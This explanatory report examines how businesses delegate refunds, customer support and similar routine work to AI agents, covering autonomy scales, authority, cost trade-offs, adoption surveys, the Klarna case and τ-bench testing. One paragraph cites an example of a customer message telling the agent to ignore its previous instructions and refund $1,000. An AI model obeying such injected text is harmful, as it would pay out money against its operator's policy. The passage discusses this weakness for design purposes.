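# How businesses hand routine tasks to AI systems, and how those systems come to run operations

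## What does a business hand over when it delegates a routine task to AI?

Businesses have long used software for work that people once did by hand, such as calculating wages and printing reorder slips. Large language models, AI systems that can read and write ordinary language, have extended this to work that used to need a clerk's reading and judgement. Companies use them to answer customers, pay refunds, reorder stock, sort job applications and draw up shift rosters. Much of this work consists of routine tasks, which are frequent, similar and individually low-stakes. A company delegates such a task when it authorises a system to decide or act within stated limits, without a person making each decision.

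Businesses increasingly hand this work to AI agents, which produce text and also take actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or placing an order. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product and engineering teams, uses a similar definition. It excludes simple chatbots and programs that only label incoming messages, because the model in them does not control the course of the work. According to the guide, an agent consists of a model, a set of tools and written instructions.

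A refund involves several pieces of work, and a company can hand some of them to an AI system and keep the rest. People still tend to say that the company has handed over "the refunds" or "the support desk".

### One refund request

Larkfield, an invented online retailer of household goods, receives about 200 refund requests a day, or some 73,000 a year. One customer writes 33 days after delivery to say that her £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She attaches a photograph, explains that she was away when the parcel came, and asks for her money back. Larkfield's policy promises a refund for damaged goods reported within 30 days of delivery.

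A person or program first has to read the claim and work out which order the customer means, what is wrong with it and what she wants. A program with fixed rules can do this only if Larkfield makes customers fill in a form with menus, whereas a language model can work from her original message.

The agent adds very little to the next step, checking the order. It looks up the delivery date and the price in the same database that ordinary software has queried for decades. A fixed rule can also apply the policy, at least in plain cases. Here, 33 is more than 30, so the rule refuses the claim.

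A clerk would look at the photograph, the customer's eight earlier orders without a complaint and the reason for the delay, and would probably approve the refund. A fixed rule can only refuse such a case or send it to the clerk. An agent can weigh the same circumstances and decide, which is why OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents and has resisted older automation. OpenAI sells the models, so its guide is better evidence of what agents are meant to do than of how good their decisions are.

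Payment takes a single instruction to the payment system. The order agent in OpenAI's guide, for example, has just two tools, one to track an order and one to start a refund. The case must then be recorded. Software can log the amount and date automatically, but the reason for paying three days late needs a written explanation, which an agent can also provide. If it does, the supervisor who reviews the decision next month will read an account written by the system that made it.

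So the agent contributes by reading text, handling unclear cases and giving written reasons. Conventional programs could already do the rest. Free text also creates a weakness that a form with menus does not have. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. The guide suggests that ordinary rule-based software may be enough for a task that involves no real judgement, no unwieldy rulebook and no free text.

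### Four degrees of delegation

Larkfield must also decide how much the system may do before a person steps in. Engineers have used scales to grade this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for remotely operating undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed the idea into a general method for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

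*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on a five-level scale by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For routine business tasks, a four-level scale is enough.

| Degree | The system's part in the kettle claim | The clerk's part | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Marks the claim "probably pay" | Reads the claim, decides and pays | Operator |
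| Draft for approval | Prepares the refund and the reply | Approves or rejects every draft | Operator or collaborator |
| Act and pass on exceptions | Pays, if the case is within its limits | Decides the cases that the system passes on | Approver |
| Act and report afterwards | Pays, and lists the payment in a daily report | Reads the report | Observer |

The match is rough. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent turns to an "approver" only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential, so the role fits a person who handles exceptions, not one who approves every draft. Their "observer" can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch, whereas a retailer that reads daily reports can normally still change the policy or chase a payment. Much of the difference between their "collaborator" and "consultant" concerns who plans a long piece of work, and a refund takes too little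 planning to divide between a person and an agent.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. Larkfield, for example, could run the same agent at any of the four degrees. Moving it from drafting to paying requires only a change in its permissions, not a better model. The degree of autonomy also doesn't show how much of the business the agent is involved in. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, separates its two lowest levels by breadth. A system at the lowest level performs a single automated task, and one at the next level performs a range of them. An agent that only pays refunds, and does so without supervision, would rank low on that scale and high on Feng and colleagues'.

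Approval limits and exceptions determine when a person steps in. An approval limit is the amount above which, or the type of case in which, a person must agree before the system acts. An exception is a case that the system passes to a person because it falls outside the system's limits or competence. OpenAI advises builders to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order would rate low, while paying out money would rate higher. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a similar rule for research teams, with broad delegation for routine, reversible actions and stronger authorisation for costly or irreversible ones.

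The £50 limit is a more dependable ground for an exception than the limits of the system's competence, because ordinary software can enforce it however the model interprets the claim. The system itself has to detect when a case is outside its competence, and Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. If the agent misreads a claim and the case looks clear-cut as a result, it raises no exception and the clerk never sees the claim.

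### Formal and real authority

At each of these degrees, Larkfield's refund supervisor keeps the right to decide, but she may not actually control the decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw a distinction, standard in economics, between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but they argue that she won't if he is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers.

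Their basic model has a superior and a subordinate who choose among several possible projects. At a cost *g*(*E*) in time and effort, the superior becomes fully informed with probability *E*. The subordinate becomes informed with probability *e*. Her favourite project would bring her a profit *B*; his favourite would bring her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. When she holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

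*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The first term covers the cases in which the principal is informed and picks a project herself. The second covers the cases in which only the agent is informed. He proposes his favourite project, and her best choice is to accept it, because some of the others would do real damage and she cannot tell which. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

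Suppose that Larkfield's supervisor closely examines 5 refund cases in 100 and that the agent has the information it needs in 95. She has formal authority over all 100 but decides only 5. The agent in effect decides about 90, and in the remaining 5 or so neither has enough information.

In the model, the superior chooses how closely to investigate. She stops when (1 − α*e*)*B*, the gain from a little more effort, equals what that effort costs her. The gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (higher *e*) or better aligned with her (higher α), so it is rational for her to scrutinize such a subordinate less. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior also leaves more of the real authority to her subordinates when she has many of them, or when she has little time before a decision must take effect.

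They also consider a subordinate who acts first and whose decisions the superior can only reverse afterwards, at a cost. The superior then steps in only when a decision loses more than it would cost to reverse. A manager who reads daily refund reports is in this position. Recovering £40 from a customer would cost more than £40 in staff time and goodwill, so her right to reverse small refunds is worth almost nothing.

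Aghion and Tirole built this model for non-routine decisions, whose results neither side knows in advance. A refund policy settles most claims before they arrive, so the model fits the unclear cases best. The human subordinate in the model also has perks and a career to think of. An AI agent has no career, and the nearest counterpart to these interests is a gap between what its instructions and training favour and what the company wants, such as a tendency towards whatever ends the conversation pleasantly. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the theory to AI decision support, argues that a system can acquire real authority just by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

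Even a suggestion from an AI system can carry authority if the employer expects staff to follow it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs around AI, describes management settings where staff had to justify departing from the system's recommendation. In its finance cases, the system made the consequential decisions and staff had to explain them to customers.

Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed superior still has some control when information is verifiable, because she can refuse to sign until the subordinate has shown her enough to rule out the harmful options. At Larkfield, every draft would have to reach the clerk with the order record and the photograph attached. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* similarly treats approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation.

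In Aghion and Tirole's account, a company gives up formal authority partly to encourage initiative, since a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to inform himself. An AI refund agent needs no such encouragement. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) instead consider how to motivate the people who work beside the AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in its account of their paper, says that people who rely on the AI may stop paying attention, and compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel. In the paper's model, a company that needs a person's effort may do better to leave the decision with that person, and may even prefer a less reliable AI system.

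### The cost test

A task is worth delegating if the labour saved is worth more than the expected cost of errors plus the cost of checking. The numbers below are illustrative.

A Larkfield clerk earns £20 an hour and spends six minutes on a request, so each request costs £2.00 in labour. The agent costs £0.10 a request, a saving of £1.90. It gets 3 requests in 100 wrong, and each wrong decision costs £15 on average, because Larkfield either pays someone with no claim or loses a customer it wrongly refused. Errors therefore cost an average of 0.03 × £15, or £0.45, a request. If nobody checks the agent's decisions, Larkfield gains £1.45 a request.

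If the clerk checks every draft, each check takes her three minutes (£1.00), and she catches 80 of every 100 errors. The errors she misses cost £0.09 a request, and redoing the ones she catches costs £0.05. Larkfield's gain falls to £0.76. Delegation passes the test with or without the check, but checking and redoing cost the company £1.05 a request and prevent £0.36 of losses.

On these figures, checking a decision saves money only if a mistake would cost more than about £44. Larkfield therefore has a reason to set an approval limit at £50, below which the agent pays without human approval, so nobody checks the kettle request. The calculation assumes, unrealistically, that the clerk makes no mistakes. If she gets 2 requests in 100 wrong, delegating without checking adds only one error per 100 requests. The calculation also assumes that Larkfield knows the agent's error rate, which it can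 learn only by checking.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model the comparison formally, with separate terms for doing the work, checking it, redoing it when an error is caught, and bearing the loss when one is missed. They find that, for any given amount of checking, a worker does best to delegate either everything or nothing. A small improvement in the AI system can therefore move a worker from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it.

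Their model also separates the worker who delegates from the institution that bears most of the loss. In its illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI system 65 per cent. If the worker cannot spot the system's errors and the task takes 4 units of effort, handing it over unchecked raises her own payoff from 0.5 to 3.1 but lowers the institution's from 6.3 to 4.9. Larkfield's clerk may have the same incentive. If her supervisor counts the drafts she clears, and nobody traces a wrong refund back to her, her best choice is to approve them unread, including those above £50.

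## Which tasks go to AI first, and how far has this gone?

One task can be much safer to delegate than another with the same labour cost and error rate, because its mistakes are found sooner or cost less to fix. Most of this difference in safety comes from five features: high volume, a written policy, quick feedback, reversible results and digital records.

A high-volume task spreads the setup cost over more cases. If Larkfield spends £20,000 connecting an agent to its order database and testing it, that comes to 27p for each of its 73,000 refund requests a year. Spread over 300 job applications, the same sum comes to £67 each. A high-volume task also produces enough cases to estimate the agent's error rate within weeks.

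A written policy gives the agent instructions and gives its supervisor a standard for checking its decisions. Quick feedback exposes mistakes without a paid checker, since a customer wrongly refused a refund will usually write back within days. Feedback is less likely to expose mistaken payments, because a customer who receives one has no reason to complain. Errors do less damage when their results can be reversed. Digital records matter because an agent can use only the information its tools can reach, so it cannot use a promise a supplier made by phone until someone types it in.

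The ratings below are rough judgements for a mid-sized retailer. "Reordering" means topping up goods the company already stocks, "purchasing" means choosing suppliers and agreeing terms, and "hiring" means sorting applications.

| Task, most suitable first | High volume | Written policy | Quick feedback | Reversible result | Digital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
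| Refunds | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reordering | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Shift scheduling | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hiring | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Purchasing | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Hiring is poorly suited to AI mainly because feedback is slow and incomplete. An employer needs months to find out whether a new recruit is good, and it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done. A manager with 500 applications for one post may still give AI the first sort, because reading them is the task she most wants to get rid of.

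### Where companies started

Companies have not followed this order. The US Census Bureau added questions about particular business functions to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among businesses that used AI, 52 per cent used it for sales and marketing, 45 per cent for strategy and business development, and 41 per cent for IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common uses. Strategy has almost none of the five features, since strategic decisions come up rarely, follow no written policy and may take years to prove right or wrong.

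Most of the mismatch comes from the difference between using AI and delegating to it. A manager who asks a chatbot to criticise her expansion plan still judges every suggestion and decides whether to expand, so slow feedback and irreversible results don't count against using AI in this way. The five features start to matter when a company considers delegating the task. The most common uses of generative AI that Bonney and colleagues recorded were writing or editing (85 per cent), searching for information or technical help (50 per cent) and analysing documents (47 per cent). Two thirds of the firms used AI only to assist with existing tasks.

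Sourcing is near the bottom because conventional software can already reorder stock by fixed rules, so a language model has less to add. The companies that buy and move the most goods have also been slow to adopt AI of any kind. In May 2026, about 14 per cent of US retail businesses used it, compared with 19.8 per cent of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

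Small firms follow the order in the table more closely. *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), a survey by the trade publication PYMNTS, found that the four most common applications were customer service, marketing, bookkeeping and sales. PYMNTS points out that small businesses often pay staff or outside contractors for this work, which gives them a visible expense to cut.

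A task can also go to AI early because nobody was doing it. Economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed people at 58 of its business customers for *Working with AI* (2026). Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes one of the cases, a dental office where an AI agent answers late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. Even an agent that handles such calls only moderately well may be better than a recording.

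There are signs that businesses are moving from using AI for writing towards using it for decisions. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its US training programme for small businesses. Among those using AI, the share using it for written marketing fell from 74 to 65 per cent in two years, while the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent (*AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, The Tribune, 2026). Financial analysis is still only advice, but the shift fits a pattern that Anthropic described in 2025, in which firms adopt a new technology for a narrow set of tasks and then for more general purposes.

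### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of US employers whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. This Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the broadest regular measure of AI use by US businesses. The share answering yes moved between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose faster, reaching 24.6 per cent in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

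Businesses had expected lower adoption. Bonney and colleagues reported business plans that implied a rate of about 22 per cent by the autumn. Firms' earlier forecasts had been fairly accurate. Federal Reserve economists (2026) found that adoption in mid-2025 matched what firms had predicted at the start of that year.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found adoption of 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, against 21.1 per cent among firms with five to nine. Adoption in the winter of 2025–26 was 18 per cent when every firm counted equally and 32 per cent when the Census researchers weighted firms by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

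The series has two breaks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which many firms would not have taken to include marketing or office work. Among the largest firms, about 12 per cent said yes to that question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the broader question that replaced it by February 2026. Much of that increase must come from the change in wording, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth in AI use.

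The second break came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results after that date, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, while yes answers fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but a fall of 0.4 points in that survey is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI.

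In the consultancy McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures come from *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor Fullstory. It also puts the share of all respondents scaling agents "across the enterprise" at about 2 in 10, which is too low to be an average of 40 and 22 per cent and so probably reflects a narrower question. Nearly 9 in 10 respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one function, but only 37 per cent reported a positive effect on operating profit.

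Anthropic (2025) classed 77 per cent of business use of its models through its API as automation in the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index. The API lets a company's own software call the model without an employee having to type. In January 2026 Anthropic again found that automation dominated API traffic, while just over half of the conversations on its chat site were "augmentation", in which the user learns, revises a draft or gets feedback. The most common tasks were mostly coding.

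The main text of the June 2026 edition does not update the API figure or give a share for office and administrative work. The 77 per cent figure is therefore more than a year old, and Anthropic had published no newer edition by mid-November.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates in these sources of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to nearly all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, attributes most of the variation between surveys to whom they sample and what they count. It cites a survey of senior leaders which implies that 78 per cent of the US labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. In another survey, about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Both figures can be true because a firm counts as an adopter even when only some of its staff use AI.

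The manager who fills in the survey may also not know that employees are using AI. Census researchers found that some employees use it at firms that have never formally adopted it. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses that the Bureau approached for its AI supplement replied, though that was still roughly 117,000 businesses.

The larger problem is that "using AI" covers everything from occasionally asking a chatbot a question to running an agent that pays refunds. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86 per cent of the business owners who replied used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 86 per cent relied on standalone chatbots and only 18 per cent used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The same people answered these questions, so differences in sampling cannot explain the gap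 between using AI and fully integrating it. These owners had all been through a business programme, so adoption among small firms in general is probably lower.

Other surveys have found similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption among workers "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it.

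A company that pilots an agent on 50 refund requests, with a clerk reviewing each one, can truthfully report that it uses AI agents, though it has not yet delegated anything. Even "scaling", the term in McKinsey's survey, doesn't specify what the agents are allowed to do, because a company can run thousands of them that only prepare drafts for approval.

Anthropic's figures have the opposite weakness. They describe real use in detail, but only of one vendor's products, and a company that sends a million requests a month counts for far more than one that sends a hundred. The 77 per cent of API traffic classed as automated could therefore come from a small number of heavy users. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user asks for a whole task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document". This can include work that isn't fully delegated, since the user may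 read every line of the translation before sending it to anyone.

The June edition does show that how much work people hand over depends strongly on the product. When someone produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation took 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work, the median session had a single human prompt. Anthropic rated the model's autonomy higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and a gap remained when it compared sessions that ran on the same model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision.

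These sources show only that AI use is common and growing, that large firms are ahead, and that a minority of businesses use agents. None of them measures how many decisions businesses have delegated to AI systems.

### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI before what they would be willing to hand over to it. Each respondent rated nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

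Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51). Workplace tasks scored 1.96, in the lower half. Respondents asked for complete automation in only 11.1 per cent of answers about workplace tasks, compared with 25.3 per cent for communication. Across all tasks, they trusted a human worker or a human-AI team more than an AI agent alone.

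In their written answers, 48 per cent wanted the system to carry out the task or produce the finished work, 66 per cent wanted help or collaboration, and about a quarter wanted both. Wheeler and colleagues call this combination "bounded autonomy". One respondent would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted to approve each booking. The evidence that people want control is weaker than the term implies, because only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a person, and those who wanted no AI at all were not asked this question.

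Respondents who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by 0.16 points on the scale after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust and other factors. If experience causes that willingness, each task people hand over makes them readier to hand over more. But because the survey was taken at one time, it may instead be that people who like the idea of automating a task are the ones who try it. Among about 9,700 Anthropic users, those who handed over whole tasks more often also believed that AI could do more of their work, and Anthropic offers both explanations.

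The preferences were also hypothetical. The respondents knew AI well, and most had a favourable view of it. They were mostly thinking about their own errands, where the person who hands over a task both saves the time and bears the mistakes. In a company, the manager who hands refunds to AI rarely processes them, and the clerks who do may have no say, though they can still obstruct the plan. Under30CEO's account of the Anthropic interviews includes a company that tried to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating approvals. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards to win them over.

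## What happened when companies gave customer support and refunds to AI?

Customer support is among the easier tasks to delegate, and companies have published more about the results than they have for most other work. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has one of the longest public records. It listed its shares in New York in September 2025, so anyone can compare its accounts with what its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said about AI.

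### Klarna's launch

In late February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models had been answering its customers for a month. In that month it held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time staff, according to OpenAI. Its tasks included managing refunds and returns. Hogg (2024), in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, reported that the average conversation had shortened from 11 minutes to two and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 per cent. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

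Klarna had already been using AI to help its support staff write answers. The new assistant resolved cases without staff, which moved Klarna from the lowest degrees of delegation to a much higher one. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said the assistant should make fewer and less severe mistakes than people do on average.

The 700 workers were employed by Klarna's outside customer service suppliers, not by Klarna itself. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company's average need had dropped from 3,000 of these workers to a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. The number of Klarna's own employees is therefore a poor measure of the assistant's effect. It fell from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024,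 according to Banking Dive, and Klarna cited AI as one of the reasons in its share prospectus. But much of that fall came before the assistant's launch, and a spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain the drop in 2023.

Klarna's figure of 700 jobs is also hard to reconcile with 2.3 million conversations. At 11 minutes each, those conversations would have taken people about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 full-time staff. Klarna's figure makes sense if support workers handle several chats at once, or if many of the conversations would never have reached a person. In either case, the number of conversations is a poor measure of how much labour the assistant replaced.

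### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring people for customer service again. He admitted that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, according to Mezha's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new staff would work remotely and choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do, and that he hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced workers Klarna still used.

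Klarna's pilot had two workers at the time, Mezha reports. Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* quotes a Klarna spokesperson calling it "a small test" that would complement the AI system. Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News when the AI system launched that customers should still be able to speak to a person. Many later accounts nevertheless treat the pilot as the moment when Klarna gave up on AI support.

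Klarna changed its mind about how much to save on human support and who should provide it. By February 2026 it was recruiting keen customers as part-time service staff (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, said in a podcast interview that the AI assistant would answer easy questions while human help became a "VIP experience", and that the company would rely less on outsourcing, according to Customer Experience Dive. He still expected Klarna to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, through people leaving rather than layoffs (Munis, 2026, *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*).

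Critics say that the assistant served customers badly. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction after the launch and said that customers rated the assistant as highly as people. Both accounts could be true, since the assistant may satisfy a customer who has forgotten a password while one who is disputing a debt gives up. The assistant gets more of the easy questions and people get more of the hard ones, so equal ratings do not show that the two would do equally well on the same case.

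### What kept growing

The assistant's workload did not shrink when Klarna started hiring. About a year after the launch, Siemiatkowski told Big Technology, an industry newsletter, that the assistant was doing the work of about 800 people. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was 853, with savings of $60 million, according to Klarna (2025). By 2025 the assistant could also tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it could not do at first.

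The growth from 700 to 853, an increase of 22 per cent, looks smaller beside Klarna's own expansion. Active customers rose by 31 per cent between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from 85 to 111 million, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), although some of them came with Stocard, an app that Klarna had absorbed. The assistant handled two thirds of enquiries in its first month and still handled two thirds in May 2025. It seems to have taken over most of the suitable work almost at once and then grown with the business.

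The number of cases is harder to interpret. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the assistant was "still dealing with about 1.3 million errands per month", compared with 2.3 million conversations in its first month. If errands and conversations are the same, and the assistant's share stayed at two thirds, Klarna's total chats would have fallen from about 3.5 million a month to 2 million while its customer base grew by tens of millions. That could happen if Klarna had removed many of the causes of complaint, or if curious customers had inflated the first month's total.

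A change of unit is the more likely explanation. One errand, such as a disputed return, can take several conversations, and the word "still" suggests that Siemiatkowski did not regard 1.3 million as a decline. Klarna's job equivalents also fit this explanation. In the first month, the company counted one job for roughly every 3,300 conversations, and a year later one for roughly every 1,600 errands, so an errand represented about twice as much human work. The figures can't rule out a real fall in volume, but because the units may differ, subtracting one from the other doesn't reliably show how the assistant's use has changed.

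Klarna's accounts suggest more modest savings. Fintech Takes found in the prospectus that customer service and operations cost the company $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger drop, $47 million, came before the assistant went live, though the earlier tool for support staff may have contributed to it. Customer Experience Dive reported that these costs were $48 million in the second quarter of 2025, up from $47 million a year earlier, and $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million.

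Klarna could save $60 million and still spend more than before, because its first estimate measured savings against what it would otherwise have spent. Revenue grew by 26 per cent in that third quarter and service costs by 19 per cent, so Klarna spent slightly less on service per dollar of revenue. Outsiders can see what Klarna spent, but they have to take its word for what it would have spent without the assistant. Leggett suspected that Klarna had presented the savings with its share sale in mind.

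### Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank and Ikea

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer-service software, began using its own AI agents on its help desk. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. The company said it had moved hundreds of these workers to other departments, such as sales, and no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. Salesforce sells the same agents to other businesses, so Benioff had a commercial reason to present the change as a success.

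Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced job cuts before it knew how much work its new AI voice bot would leave for staff. In July 2025 it said that 45 customer-service jobs were redundant after it introduced the bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been wrong, and let the workers keep their jobs.

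The bank's figure for calls avoided may have been accurate. A bot can deflect 2,000 calls a week while other causes add more than 2,000, leaving staff with more calls than before. If the bank had waited a few months before announcing redundancies, it could have seen this in its own call records. Instead it had to reverse the decision within weeks, which was fairly easy because the staff had not yet left.

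According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, a chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, handled about 47 per cent of customer enquiries, and Ingka retrained many of the roughly 8,500 affected staff as interior design advisers. The design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Some of that revenue would presumably have come without the retraining, but Ingka kept experienced employees available for cases that a chatbot could not resolve.

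### How developers test support agents

None of these companies has published its AI system's error rate on refunds. The best public evidence on reliability comes from tests with invented customers. The most widely used is *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service.

A second language model plays the customer. It receives instructions that the agent under test can't see, such as to return one item from an order and exchange another, and reveals the details gradually, as a real customer would. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing orders in a mock database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. Even a polite agent fails if it refunded the wrong item or paid a claim that the policy forbids.

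Yao and colleagues also repeated each task several times, because a company needs its agent to treat the same request the same way every time. Their measure, pass^*k* (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of succeeding on all *k* tries is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

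| Success on one try | Eight in a row | Thirty in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 4% |
| 95% | 66% | 21% |
| 98% | 85% | 55% |
| 99% | 92% | 74% |

Larkfield's agent makes 3 errors in 100 requests. If eight customers each reported the same kind of cracked kettle, it would treat all eight correctly 78 per cent of the time. It would get through a full day of 200 requests without a mistake about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.97<sup>200</sup>). On an average day it would make six mistakes, and their yearly cost is easy to underestimate.

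Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes a run of successes on the same task more likely than the average success rate suggests. Suppose that an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average is 90 per cent, but its chance of eight successes in a row, averaged over the tasks, is 58 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if every task were equally hard. When OpenAI's GPT-4o took the retail part of the test in 2024, it succeeded on about 61 per cent of single tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have managed eight in a row only 2 per cent of the time. It actually did so a little under 25 per cent of the time, because it succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others.

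If the agent's failures cluster in recognisable cases, such as orders paid for with two cards, a company can send those cases to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. This doesn't work when failures are random, because the company can't tell in advance which cases need a clerk.

Scores have since risen steeply. A successor, *τ²-bench* (2025), added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to act, such as by changing a phone setting. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34 per cent of those tasks when the test appeared. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 98.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, which implies a success rate of at least 90 per cent for eight attempts in a row. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 99.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 91.9 per cent on the retail tasks, which are closer to Larkfield's work. Developers have released stronger models since then, so these scores are best read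 as a minimum.

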